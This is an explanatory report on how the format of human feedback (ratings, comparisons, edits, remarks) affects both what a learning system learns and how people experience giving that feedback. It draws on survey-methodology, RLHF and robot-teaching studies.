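# Asking people in the format they prefer or in the format that teaches most

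## What are feedback formats, and where does the conflict come from?

A feedback format is the form in which a person gives input to a system that learns from people, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a choice between two options, a correction or a typed remark. Survey designers have long had to choose among such formats, and designers of recommender systems, teachable robots and chatbots now face the same choice. The format can make a large difference to what a system learns from the same opinion, and to how much time and patience a person needs to express it. People sometimes prefer a format that teaches the system less than another would.

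To draft emails and reports well for one user, a writing assistant has to learn her preferences for things like length, formality and adjectives. She would rather type an occasional remark, such as "too stiff", when something annoys her. Over a month, the assistant would learn more if it showed her two versions of every draft and she picked the better one. She finds that tedious, even though she would get to use the improved drafts. Someone has to decide how often to show her two drafts when she asked for one.

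### The main formats

| Format | What the user does | Possible answers | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Clicks up or down on a draft | 2 | Whether the draft passed, without a reason |
| Stars | Gives one to five stars | 5 | Roughly how good it was, on her private scale |
| Slider | Drags a marker from poor to excellent | About 100 | The same, in finer steps that may be mostly noise |
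| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | 2 | Which is better, though perhaps neither is good |
| Ranking | Puts several drafts in order | 24 for four drafts | Every pairwise order among them |
| Correction | Edits the draft | Open | A better version, and where the draft fell short |
| Demonstration | Writes the text herself | Open | An example of what she wants |
| Free text | Types a remark | Open | A reason, and often a general rule |
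| Observed behaviour | Nothing extra; the system records how she reads and reacts | Open | Hints that need interpretation |

Comparisons are the usual format for training language models, although each one conveys little information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency. A user may give the same draft four stars on Monday and three on Friday, whereas a comparison gives them another draft to judge it against. Rankings convey more information than comparisons but require more thought.

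Formats also differ in who initiates the feedback. Users decide when to click a thumbs button, but the system decides when to ask for a comparison, such as after every draft. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call volunteered feedback proactive and requested feedback reactive, and they note that the same click means different things in the two cases. A user who volunteers a thumbs up or down probably loved or hated that draft, but it is hard to tell what she thought of the drafts she didn't rate.

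Volunteered thumbs are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant and found thumbs on 0.6% of turns. About 8% of turns contained a usable hint in the developers' own words, mostly complaints. So these developers were already doing roughly what the user of the writing assistant would like to do, though they were trying to get their code fixed rather than to teach the assistant. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds such follow-up messages helpful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

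Corrections seem like a good compromise, since the user would fix the draft anyway. In 2024, Gao and colleagues built a framework called PRELUDE on this idea. The assistant drafts a text, the user edits it, and the system infers her preferences from the two versions before drafting the next one. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried a simplified version and analysed the edits of 30 people. Only one of their two learning methods produced summaries that people changed less as the session went on. Everyone in that group seemed to be only cutting sentences, which the researchers took as a sign of fatigue.

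A ready-made draft may also anchor the person who edits it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts for tasks in which personal style mattered to them. The edited texts moved towards the participants' own writing but stayed closer to the AI's, and participants often still thought the texts represented them. A system that learned only from these edits would underestimate how far its drafts were from the participants' taste. A demonstration written from scratch would avoid the anchor and teach the system more, but Gröner and Chiou expect that writing one would also make the assistant less pleasant to use.

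Preferences can also be inferred from observed behaviour, without asking the user anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 consenting crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. From the text alone, a model predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, little better than chance. With mouse and gaze data, it reached 64%. Someone who objects to reading two drafts may well object more to being recorded by a webcam.

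### What "preferred" can mean

The format people say they prefer, the one they choose when offered several, and the one they enjoy using may all differ. In their map of feedback types, Metz and colleagues treat satisfaction and choice as separate measures and warn that other factors can distort what people choose. For example, a user may click the thumb button only because it is next to her pointer.

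Stated preferences can also be unreliable. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of email situations and asked in which they would rather have AI help with the draft. Across 750 choices, the effort of composing the email mattered most and urgency had no measurable effect. Asked afterwards what had driven their choices, the participants ranked urgency first. The researchers call this a complete inversion, though the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. A rule based on the stated reasons predicted 57.7% of choices, against 61.3% for a rule based on behaviour. The study concerns when people want help, so it is only indirect evidence about how they want to give feedback. Still, it suggests that the user's "I'd rather type" should not settle the matter. After a week of comparisons,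 she might find them quick, or worse than she feared.

### How a system learns from the answers

The best-known use of such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error towards a high score, but somebody has to write the scoring rule, and nobody can write one for "a good email". In RLHF, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, people instead judge samples of the model's output. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The cycle can repeat as the outputs change. For comparisons, the usual assumption is that the chance of a person picking draft A over draft B depends only on *d*, A's score minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A therefore has a 50% chance of being picked if the scores are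 equal and an 88% chance if it scores two points higher.

Because human answers are expensive, active learning lets the learner choose its own questions so that it needs fewer answers. It typically picks the questions about which its current predictions are most uncertain. The uncertainty has to be something an answer can reduce. If a user likes two drafts equally well, her choice between them is hard to predict, but it is close to a coin toss and teaches the learner almost nothing. *VISTA* (2026), a system that infers a person's values from a few survey questions, is a recent example of active learning. After each answer, it estimates how much every remaining question would help to predict the responses of interest and asks the best one. It stops when even the best question would add little.

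A learner can select the format in the same way as the question. Ghosal and colleagues, whose 2023 work Kaufmann and colleagues summarise, found that demonstrations teach more than comparisons when the person is highly reliable, and that comparisons do better when she is less so. This is where the conflict comes from. A learner that selects by expected information alone will pick the format the user dislikes whenever it promises to teach more, because her dislike does not enter the calculation. (It can enter, if the designer counts her effort as a cost.)

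### What "teaches most" can mean

Information gain is the expected drop in a learner's uncertainty from one answer, measured in bits. Suppose the writing assistant has narrowed the user's taste to four equally likely possibilities: short and plain, short and ornate, long and plain, or long and ornate. It shows her a short draft and a long one that are otherwise alike. Her choice halves the possibilities, which is a gain of one bit. A second choice, between a plain draft and an ornate one, would leave only one possibility.

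That assumes she always answers in line with her taste. If she sometimes skims or misclicks, and so does this only nine times in ten, her answer carries 0.53 bits. At three times in four, it carries 0.19. The number of possible answers also limits the information to one bit for a thumbs up or down or a comparison, 2.3 bits for a five-star rating, and 4.6 bits for a ranking of four drafts. A typed remark has a higher limit. "Too long, and too flowery" answers both questions and carries two bits, provided the system understands it.

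So per answer, the format the user prefers may well be the more informative one. Studies of this question appear to conflict because they measure different things. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down a person's goals more than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can involve any two behaviours, while a demonstration or correction bears only on behaviours with the same starting point. But the theorem covers everything a format could convey with unlimited questions, not how much a single answer conveys. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) gave simulated learners similar amounts of feedback in six formats, and descriptions of what is good or bad in general mostly did best. Their software computed those descriptions from the true scores, so they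 were probably more precise than any human remark would be.

Formats also compare differently when measured per second of the person's time. A comparison takes one click, but first the user has to read a second draft. Showing more options at once can spread the reading time over more comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had experts judge simulated behaviours for a fixed 21 minutes with each tool. They expressed more preferences when they could compare whole groups than when they saw pairs, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

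Over a longer period, how much the assistant learns also depends on how often the user gives feedback. If the assistant writes one draft a day and the user types two remarks a month, worth two bits each, it learns four bits. If she answers one comparison a day instead, thirty comparisons at 0.53 bits each give nearly 16 bits, or somewhat less because later answers partly repeat earlier ones. (The numbers are invented, and a real taste has far more than four possibilities.) Each comparison teaches less than a remark, but the comparisons teach much more in total because they are more frequent. If she gets fed up and stops after a week, though, she has given at most 3.7 bits, and the occasional remarks would have taught more. Much of the conflict over format is therefore about how often the system may ask and who decides when.

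A question that takes more effort than it saves today can also be worth asking if the user will return with more tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that takes 0.15 units of the user's effort and improves each later task by 0.05. The improvement to one task is smaller than the effort, but over four tasks it adds up to 0.20. However, in the paper's tests with artificial user profiles, an agent that asked about every unknown preference did worse than one that never asked, after accounting for the effort of asking.

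### Who gains from the answers

In that example, the person who answers also gets the benefit, but often she gets only part of it or none. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring chatbot that answers every question twice, in two styles, and has the student pick one, much as the writing assistant does at its most demanding. The system uses the choices of earlier students to guess what the next one will prefer. With language models playing the students, this removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss that came from showing styles at random. The first students benefit less, because the system has no earlier choices to use. And because the two styles must differ, every student is shown a second-best answer each time, even if the system can predict her taste perfectly. She sees these weaker answers partly so that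 the system can serve later students better.

The company that runs the system (the operator) also gains. Nam and colleagues suggest using the hints in developers' messages to build training data and identify the most frustrated users, and they found a weak link between negative messages and leaving the product. The user may also benefit from a better product, but her interests can differ from the operator's, and she usually cannot tell whose interests a given question serves. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises social and ethical questions about systems that experiment on their users autonomously. A system runs a small experiment of this kind when it shows a user a second draft because it cannot confidently predict her reaction.

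The developer of the writing assistant therefore has to choose a format based on what each one teaches, how much it burdens the user and who benefits. If the developer chooses the informative format against the user's wishes, a separate question is how that affects her consent and her autonomy, meaning her standing to direct her own choices, including how she expresses herself. She agreed to have help with her emails, but it is much less clear that she agreed to judge two versions of each one.

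## Do people dislike the formats that teach most?

People mostly don't dislike the formats that teach most, at least among rating scales. They like scales with a moderate number of options best, and these also teach more than the simplest scales. What people like does conflict with what teaches most when the format is finer, such as a slider, including in an experiment in which people taught a robot. But most of this evidence depends on the assumption that different formats measure the same preference, only more or less precisely, and that assumption is badly wrong for some questions.

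### Thumbs, stars and sliders

*Rating*, by Sparling and Sen (2011), compares four scales that were common on websites at the time: a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a 100-point slider. In the study, 348 people rated films and the helpfulness of product reviews, giving 12,847 ratings in all. Each person used all four scales, two on films and two on reviews. Sparling and Sen timed every page and asked people at the end how much they had liked using each scale. Nobody could choose a scale, so "preferred" here means that people liked using it.

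| Scale | Seconds per film shown | Seconds per review shown | Share of items rated | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like button | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

Finer scales took longer to use, but the fastest scale was not the most liked. The like button was the quickest, yet 47% of people disliked it, perhaps because it gave them no way to object. 83% of people liked stars and only 54% liked thumbs, although the difference in time was not statistically significant. The slider was the slowest and least liked.

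Rating a film took nearly two thirds longer with the slider than with the like button, but rating a review took only about a quarter longer. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall or read the item, then decide on a rating. Remembering a film is quick, so most of the time goes into deciding, while most of the time spent on a review goes into reading it. If that is right, the writing assistant could replace thumbs with stars and take almost no extra time from its user, who reads the draft anyway.

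The time people take to give a rating may not capture how hard they are thinking, so the researchers also put a button in the corner of the screen and told people to click it when it turned red. Someone concentrating hard on a rating should take longer to notice the change. People clicked the red button slightly faster when they were rating with the like button, but their speed did not differ reliably among the other three scales. For those three, rating time seems to be a reasonable measure of effort.

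Participants may have liked stars partly out of habit. Netflix used them when the survey ran in 2010, and a quarter of the participants came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose users were accustomed to rating films. The survey also awarded points for rating quickly and accurately, which few websites do.

### How many bits a rating carries

Sparling and Sen measured how much effort each scale takes and how much people like it, but not how much it teaches. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how much a scale teaches in *How Many Bits Per Rating* by comparing the answers of people who had rated the same things twice. Suppose someone rates a few hundred films, giving half a thumbs up and half a thumbs down, and rates them all again a month later. If the second set of answers were unrelated to the first, the two would match half the time and share no information. If they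 matched every time, they would share one bit per film. If they match 86% of the time, they share about 0.42 bits per film.

For scales with more options, the shared information (mutual information) is a sum over all possible pairs of a first answer *a* and a second answer *b*:

I = Σ P(*a*, *b*) × log₂ [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Here P(*a*, *b*) is how often the pair occurs, and P(*a*) × P(*b*) is how often it would occur if the two answers were unrelated.

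This number is a lower bound on what one rating reveals about a person's taste. Both answers are noisy, so comparing them counts the noise twice. In the thumbs example, each answer has to agree with the person's taste about 93% of the time for the two to match 86% of the time, and an answer that accurate carries 0.62 bits about the taste. The method also assumes the taste stays the same and nothing else links the two answers. Someone who remembers last month's rating and repeats it will make the scale look more informative than it is.

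Kluver and colleagues applied the method to film ratings that Cosley and colleagues had collected on three scales. Thumbs up or down carried 0.423 bits per rating, a six-point scale from −3 to +3 without a zero carried 0.825, and a ten-point scale of five stars in half-star steps carried 0.813. Going from two options to six nearly doubled the information, but going from six to ten added nothing. A ten-point rating could carry up to 3.3 bits, but the measured amount was about a quarter of that because people are inconsistent and use some options far more than others.

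Dividing the bits in a rating by the seconds it takes gives bits per second. Thumbs took 3.91 seconds per film in Sparling and Sen's survey, so they yield 0.423 / 3.91 = 0.108 bits per second. Kluver and colleagues calculate 0.188 for the ten-point half-star scale. A minute of rating films would then teach a system 6.5 bits with thumbs and 11.3 bits with half-stars.

These rates are rough, because the bits come from one group of people and the times from another. Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. The figure of 0.188 implies 4.33 seconds per film, a plausible value between their times for five stars and for the slider. Their times are also per film shown, and people skipped films they had not seen, rating 56% on average, so each rating took about seven seconds of page time. Counting time per rating lowers the bits per second for both scales. It also reduces the ten-point scale's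 lead from about 74% to about 63%, if people skip as many items with half-stars as they did with whole stars. Even so, a ten-point rating would have to take 7.5 seconds per film shown, nearly twice as long as thumbs, for the two scales to yield the same bits per second.

Cosley's data did not include five whole stars, the scale people liked best. At 4.09 seconds per film, whole stars need to yield only 0.44 bits per answer to match thumbs per second, and they very probably yield more, since a six-option scale yielded 0.825. So for films, whole stars seem to be both better liked and more informative than thumbs, per answer and per second. The slider would need to yield 0.96 bits per answer to match half-stars per second. In simulations by Kluver and colleagues, information levelled off as the number of options grew, so a slider might yield slightly more information per answer than stars but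 still less per second. A designer who wants to learn quickly has little reason to impose a slider on people who dislike it.

Stars lose their advantage when people use only the two ends of the scale. Sparling and Sen mention that YouTube replaced its five stars with thumbs after finding that only 5% of ratings were two, three or four stars. YouTube's users volunteered their ratings, which tends to leave out lukewarm opinions, whereas people in the survey rated a whole page of films on request. Stars may therefore teach a system much more than thumbs when it asks people for ratings, but hardly more when people volunteer them.

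### Scales that are too coarse or too fine

*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) covers more scale lengths. In the study, 149 people, mostly undergraduates, rated aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as promptness and cleanliness. Everyone answered the same questions on scales of every length from 2 to 11 points, and on a 101-point scale where they wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them did it again. The researchers calculated each scale's test–retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's first and second scores. People also rated each scale from 0 to 100 on how easy and quick it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

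| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Easy to use | 78.6 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| Quick to use | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Expresses my feelings | 17.8 | 40.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 79.3 |

Reliability peaked at 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those two. The differences are small, and reliability is not the same as information, but the pattern resembles the one in the film data, with a gain up to about seven options and little or none after ten.

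Whether people prefer the more informative scales depends on which of the three judgements is used. Respondents rated two and three points quickest to use, but two points scored only 17.8 for expressing feelings, far below any other scale. The average of the three judgements is highest for ten points, at 80.7, and lowest for two, at 61.0. This average gives speed and expression equal weight, though a person in a hurry would give speed more. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points in general, and five or even three when people are short of time.

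The 101-point scale scored highest for expression, which seems inconsistent with the slider's unpopularity. People may like having fine distinctions available but dislike the work of making them. Or Sparling and Sen's participants may have disliked the slider itself, since they had to drag a handle or type a number for every item on a page, whereas a star rating took a single click.

Both studies thus find a range of scale lengths in which people's preferences largely match what is useful to the system. Shorter scales frustrate people and teach the system little, while longer ones take more time to answer and teach it almost nothing more. A system that only offers thumbs-up/down ratings because they are quick may be giving up information that people would have been glad to provide.

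### Teaching a robot

Rating scales are fairly similar to one another. A clearer conflict appears in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), in which people taught a robot arm how they wanted it to serve a drink. They watched two videos of the robot, which differed in things like the drink, the speed, and whether the arm passed over a pan. In the choice format, they picked the better video or answered "about equal". In the slider format, they dragged a marker towards the better video to show how much better it was.

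When a person chooses between videos, the robot learns only which one they prefer, whereas a slider answer also lets it learn by how much, which rules out more of the preferences the person might have. The paper proves that if people answered with perfect accuracy, the slider could never leave the robot with a larger worst-case error. Real people place sliders imprecisely, so the researchers tested the formats in two experiments with 18 and 14 people. Each person answered ten questions per format. The robot then had to predict ten further answers, and its score was the logarithm of the probability it had given to those answers, so numbers closer to zero are better.

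The robot learned more from slider answers than from choices. When it picked questions by expected information gain, it scored −28.8 after slider answers and −46.0 after choices. With random questions, the scores were −36.2 and −51.2. But people found choosing easier, rating its ease at 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in the two experiments, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider. They also didn't feel that the slider let them express more, although it allowed finer answers.

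Wilde and colleagues consider the loss of ease minor compared with the gain in learning, but the trade looks worse for the people answering the questions. After each set of questions, they watched the robot serve the drink in the way it had learned, and they were about equally satisfied whichever format they had used. Ten choices were apparently enough to find a good way of serving a drink. The slider mostly added knowledge of how people would compare the inferior ways, which matters if the robot will later face new situations but had no visible benefit for these participants. Better-chosen questions did seem to help them when they used the slider. They rated the resulting behaviour 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 when the questions were random, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A designer can thus make the learner more efficient by choosing better questions, without asking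 people to use a format they find harder.

The content of a question also affects how people feel about answering it. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon three kitchen skills by moving its arm. The robot then asked them one of three kinds of question about each skill. In a label question, the robot shows a motion and asks whether it is correct. In a demonstration question, it asks the person to perform the skill from a new starting point, and in a feature question, it asks about a general property of the task.

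| Question | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

People clearly thought feature questions were the smartest. Most found label questions the easiest, though with 18 people the differences in ease could be due to chance. Label questions were quick to answer but slow to ask, because the robot had to act out the whole motion while the person waited. Counting the time to ask and to answer, a feature question took about 17 seconds, about as long as a label question and half as long as a demonstration.

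Cakmak and Thomaz scripted the questions in advance and did not run a learning algorithm on the answers, so they could not measure which kind of question taught most. The participants also disagreed about this, with eight ranking demonstrations the most informative and another eight ranking them the least. Each kind of question was used with only one skill, so some of the differences may come from the skill (cereal, salt or soda) rather than the kind of question.

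Still, people seem to find feature questions natural. In a separate experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn abstract tasks from videos and ask the experimenter whatever they liked. Participants asked about 41 questions each, and 82% were feature questions. The teacher's opinion of a question also matters. In the researchers' earlier work, people sometimes ignored a robot's questions, particularly ones they thought were bad. For the writing assistant, a feature question might be "Should emails to clients always be short?" Its user might well prefer answering that to reading thirty pairs of drafts, and the answer would apply to every later email. But the system would have to find a property that matters and put it into words she understands, which Cakmak and Thomaz consider the hard part. A plain yes can also mislead. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal and didn't mention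 until the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box.

### Do different formats measure the same thing?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that two ways of asking about the same preference sometimes produce systematically contradictory answers. This would not happen if formats differed only in how precisely they measure an existing preference, as this report has assumed so far.

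The classic demonstration is Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs of bets was this:

- The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe one (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and $3.94 for the risky one (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2). The researchers first asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they showed the students the bets one at a time and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. A student who would rather play the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the risky one. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price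 on the risky one 83% of the time.

Carelessness cannot explain this, because careless errors should go in both directions at similar rates. Students who had chosen the risky bet put a higher price on the safe one only 6% of the time. They also felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers asked for buying prices instead of selling prices. It also persisted when 14 men played the bets for real money after careful instruction, with reversal rates of 56% in the expected direction and 11% in the other.

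Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. To name a price, they start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is usually too small for risky bets, which people will probably lose. Selling prices for these bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. A choice has no such starting point, so people compare the bets feature by feature. One participant explained that his valuation of a bet had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

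Tversky, Sattath and Slovic generalised the idea in 1988 in a theory called contingent weighting, in which the weight people give each aspect of an option depends on the kind of answer they have to give. People who choose between options tend to favour the one that is better on the most important aspect. People who have to match two options, by stating how much of one thing would make up for a lack of another, give the remaining aspects more weight. Many psychologists go further and hold that people often have no existing value to report and construct one when asked, partly from the question itself. There is no obvious reason why feedback formats should be exempt, and people's ratings and rankings of language models' outputs can also disagree.

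Kluver and colleagues define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one valued something. By that definition, a bias that a format produces every time counts as part of the preference, and so does a habit of clicking the middle star to save effort. This is a problem for any count of bits that relies on repeated answers.

The bets show how large the error can be. The students were very consistent in their pricing, and 70% of them never put a higher price on the safe bet in any pair. Had everyone priced the bets a second time and repeated themselves exactly, the repeated-answer method would have credited each comparison of prices with about 0.52 bits. But suppose a learner wants to know which bet a student would choose to play. From the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report, knowing which bet the student priced higher provides only 0.02 bits about that. Nearly all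 of the apparent information would concern how people price bets. (This is an extreme case, since the researchers designed the pairs to produce reversals.)

A better test is to ask in one format and check the answers against another, because information that two formats share is less likely to be a product of either. Wilde and colleagues did something like this because they worried that a robot trained on slider answers might only have learned people's slider habits. They repeated their analysis with a test set that was half slider answers and half choices, and the slider-trained robot still predicted people's answers better. This is modest evidence, since each of the 18 people gave only six test answers, but it suggests that the robot learned something from the slider answers about what people wanted.

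Some preferences look stable across formats. In Preston and Colman's study, scores on any two of the eleven scales had correlations between 0.84 and 0.98, with the lowest for the two shortest scales. The participants were judging real places they knew, whereas the bets were unfamiliar, almost equal in value, and hard to convert into a price. Someone who cannot stand ornate prose will probably show it whether they respond with thumbs, stars, edits or remarks. But Preston and Colman's participants circled or wrote numbers for the same questions in one sitting, and the scales differed in little except length. Their agreement is good evidence that a designer can swap a seven-point scale for a ten-point one, but much weaker evidence that a designer can swap ratings for comparisons or free text.

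The students' reactions to their own reversals were mixed. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men who had played for money and pressed them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after the interviewer showed how someone could exploit them by repeatedly selling them the risky bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who gave in may have recognised a mistake or just wanted the interview to end. The other two may have had no preference between the bets that was independent of how they were asked.

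Active learning could make the problem worse. A system that chooses questions whose answers it cannot yet predict will often ask about trade-offs, such as a short but stiff email against a long but friendly one. Those are the questions where the format is most likely to sway the answer. High information gain is therefore a good reason to override the format a person prefers only if her answers also predict what she would want when the system uses them. The writing assistant could check this easily by testing whether the comparisons predict how heavily she edits the drafts she sends.

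## What happens to survey answers when people are asked in a way they would not choose?

People who have to answer a survey in a way they would not choose seem to take more shortcuts, and many do not answer at all. The evidence about shortcuts comes mainly from one small experiment, while that about refusals comes from dozens of larger ones. Asking people what they prefer, or offering them several options at once, helps less than one might expect.

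Most of this evidence concerns survey mode, the channel used to ask the questions, such as mail, web, telephone or an in-person interview. A mode is not quite a feedback format, since the same question can be asked by mail or on a screen. But researchers can randomly assign modes to thousands of people, who are free to ignore the survey. The people who rated films or taught robots, by contrast, had agreed to use whatever format they were given.

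### Satisficing

Answering a question carefully takes four steps: understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgement from what one finds, and fitting that judgement to the available answers. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that when this takes a lot of effort, some people give an answer that is just good enough. He called this satisficing, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In the weak form, people go through all four steps carelessly and settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. In the strong form, they skip the memory search and the judgement and pick something that looks reasonable, such as "don't know" or the same rating for every item.

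According to the theory, people are more likely to satisfice when the question is difficult and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it well. The mode then affects which errors result. People who stop at the first acceptable answer will favour the top of a written list. But when an interviewer reads the options aloud, people will tend to favour the last one because it is freshest in their minds, as *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains.

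An unwanted mode could make satisficing more likely by making it harder to answer, as a web survey might for someone who rarely uses a computer, or by making people less willing to try. Whether people satisfice also depends on whether the question allows a shortcut.

### Formats that make shortcuts easy

Suppose the writing assistant asks a user what was wrong with a draft and lists seven possible faults. The user could tick the ones that apply (a check-all list) or answer yes or no to each (a forced-choice list). In a check-all list, an unticked box may mean that the fault was absent or that she stopped reading halfway down, and the data don't show which. *The Effect of Answering in a Preferred Versus a Non-Preferred Survey Mode* (Smyth, Olson and Kasabian, 2014) cites earlier experiments in which people reported between 0.17 and 0.52 more items on average when they had to answer each one.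 Most of the extra answers are probably real, although a column of yes/no questions may lead some people to agree too readily.

Grids, which list many items against one set of answers, encourage people to choose the same answer for every item. Showing the items one at a time reduces this in both mail and web surveys, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Research eyes optimized design for web, mail surveys*.

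People who are asked to rank items can't give them all the same score. In 1985, Duane Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings with rankings in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Some people rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners, while others picked the most and least important ones. On average, the two formats put the qualities in much the same order. But they gave different results for how individuals differed and how those differences related to social background.

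One likely reason is that a parent who calls all 13 qualities very important has revealed nothing about which she values most. *Satisficing*, an early report on data from the same survey, links such shortcuts to topics that people care little about and warns that the shortcuts can dramatically distort correlations. Careless ratings may therefore have little effect on an average but still ruin conclusions about individuals. This is a problem for the writing assistant because it is trying to learn one person's taste.

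Rankings have drawbacks too. Thirteen qualities form 78 pairs, so a full ranking requires far more thought than 13 separate ratings, and survey researchers have generally found that people take longer over rankings and enjoy them less. Rankings can also create differences that aren't there, since a parent who values honesty and good manners equally still has to rank one above the other. And a ranking doesn't show whether she cares much about any of the 13.

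### The Nebraska experiment

Researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln tested whether people take more shortcuts when they answer in a mode they don't want. In a 2008 telephone survey, 1,811 Nebraskans said which mode they would prefer for a future survey. About half wanted an interviewer, nearly always by home phone, 25% wanted mail and 20% wanted the web. The next year, the researchers wrote to 1,229 of them who had agreed to further research and randomly assigned each person to mail only, web only, mail first and web later, or web first and mail later.

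In all, 565 people replied. The response rate was 25.4% in the web-only group and around 50% in each of the other three. Olson, Smyth and Wood reported in 2012 that people were more likely to respond when surveyed in the mode they had said they preferred. But 62% of the respondents who had preferred the web answered by mail.

Smyth and colleagues then looked at the quality of the answers from the 559 respondents who had stated a preference. The researchers had printed the same 45 questions in two layouts, which they also assigned at random. One question listed seven ways of saving money, such as eating out less or putting off buying a car, and asked people either to check all that applied or to answer yes or no to each. Another asked people to write down their biggest challenges for the coming year, in a small box or a large one. A large box suggests that the researchers expect a long answer,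 and leaving it empty takes the least effort.

| Result | Answered in preferred mode | Answered in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| Savings reported, check-all list | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| Savings reported, forced yes/no | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Left the small box empty | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Left the large box empty | 7.1% | 18.0% |

People in a non-preferred mode behaved as the theory predicts. They reported fewer savings on the check-all list, which let them skim, and were more than twice as likely to leave the box empty when it was large than when it was small. People in their preferred mode unexpectedly showed the opposite pattern, reporting more savings on the check-all list and skipping the small box more often. With only 65 to 70 people per version, these reversals could easily be chance, and the researchers had no good explanation for the reversal in reported savings.

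Averaged over both layouts, the two groups had almost the same results. They reported 1.5 and 1.6 savings, left the box empty 12% and 13% of the time, and wrote 6.3 and 6.5 words when they did answer. The unwanted mode therefore did not make answers worse overall. The groups did react differently to the layout, but only on some questions. In a grid of nine items about parks, restaurants and other local amenities, people left fewer items blank when every row repeated the answer labels, whether or not they were using the mode they preferred. The researchers suspect that people found this topic easy and interesting enough to answer properly anyway.

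A more demanding format can also collect more information from fewer people, as the large box did. Among people in a non-preferred mode, those who filled in the large box wrote an average of 7.9 words, and those who filled in the small one wrote 5.2. When empty boxes are counted as zero words, the averages are 6.5 and 4.8 words per respondent. The large box is therefore better for a researcher who wants as much text as possible, and the small one is better for a researcher who wants to hear from everybody.

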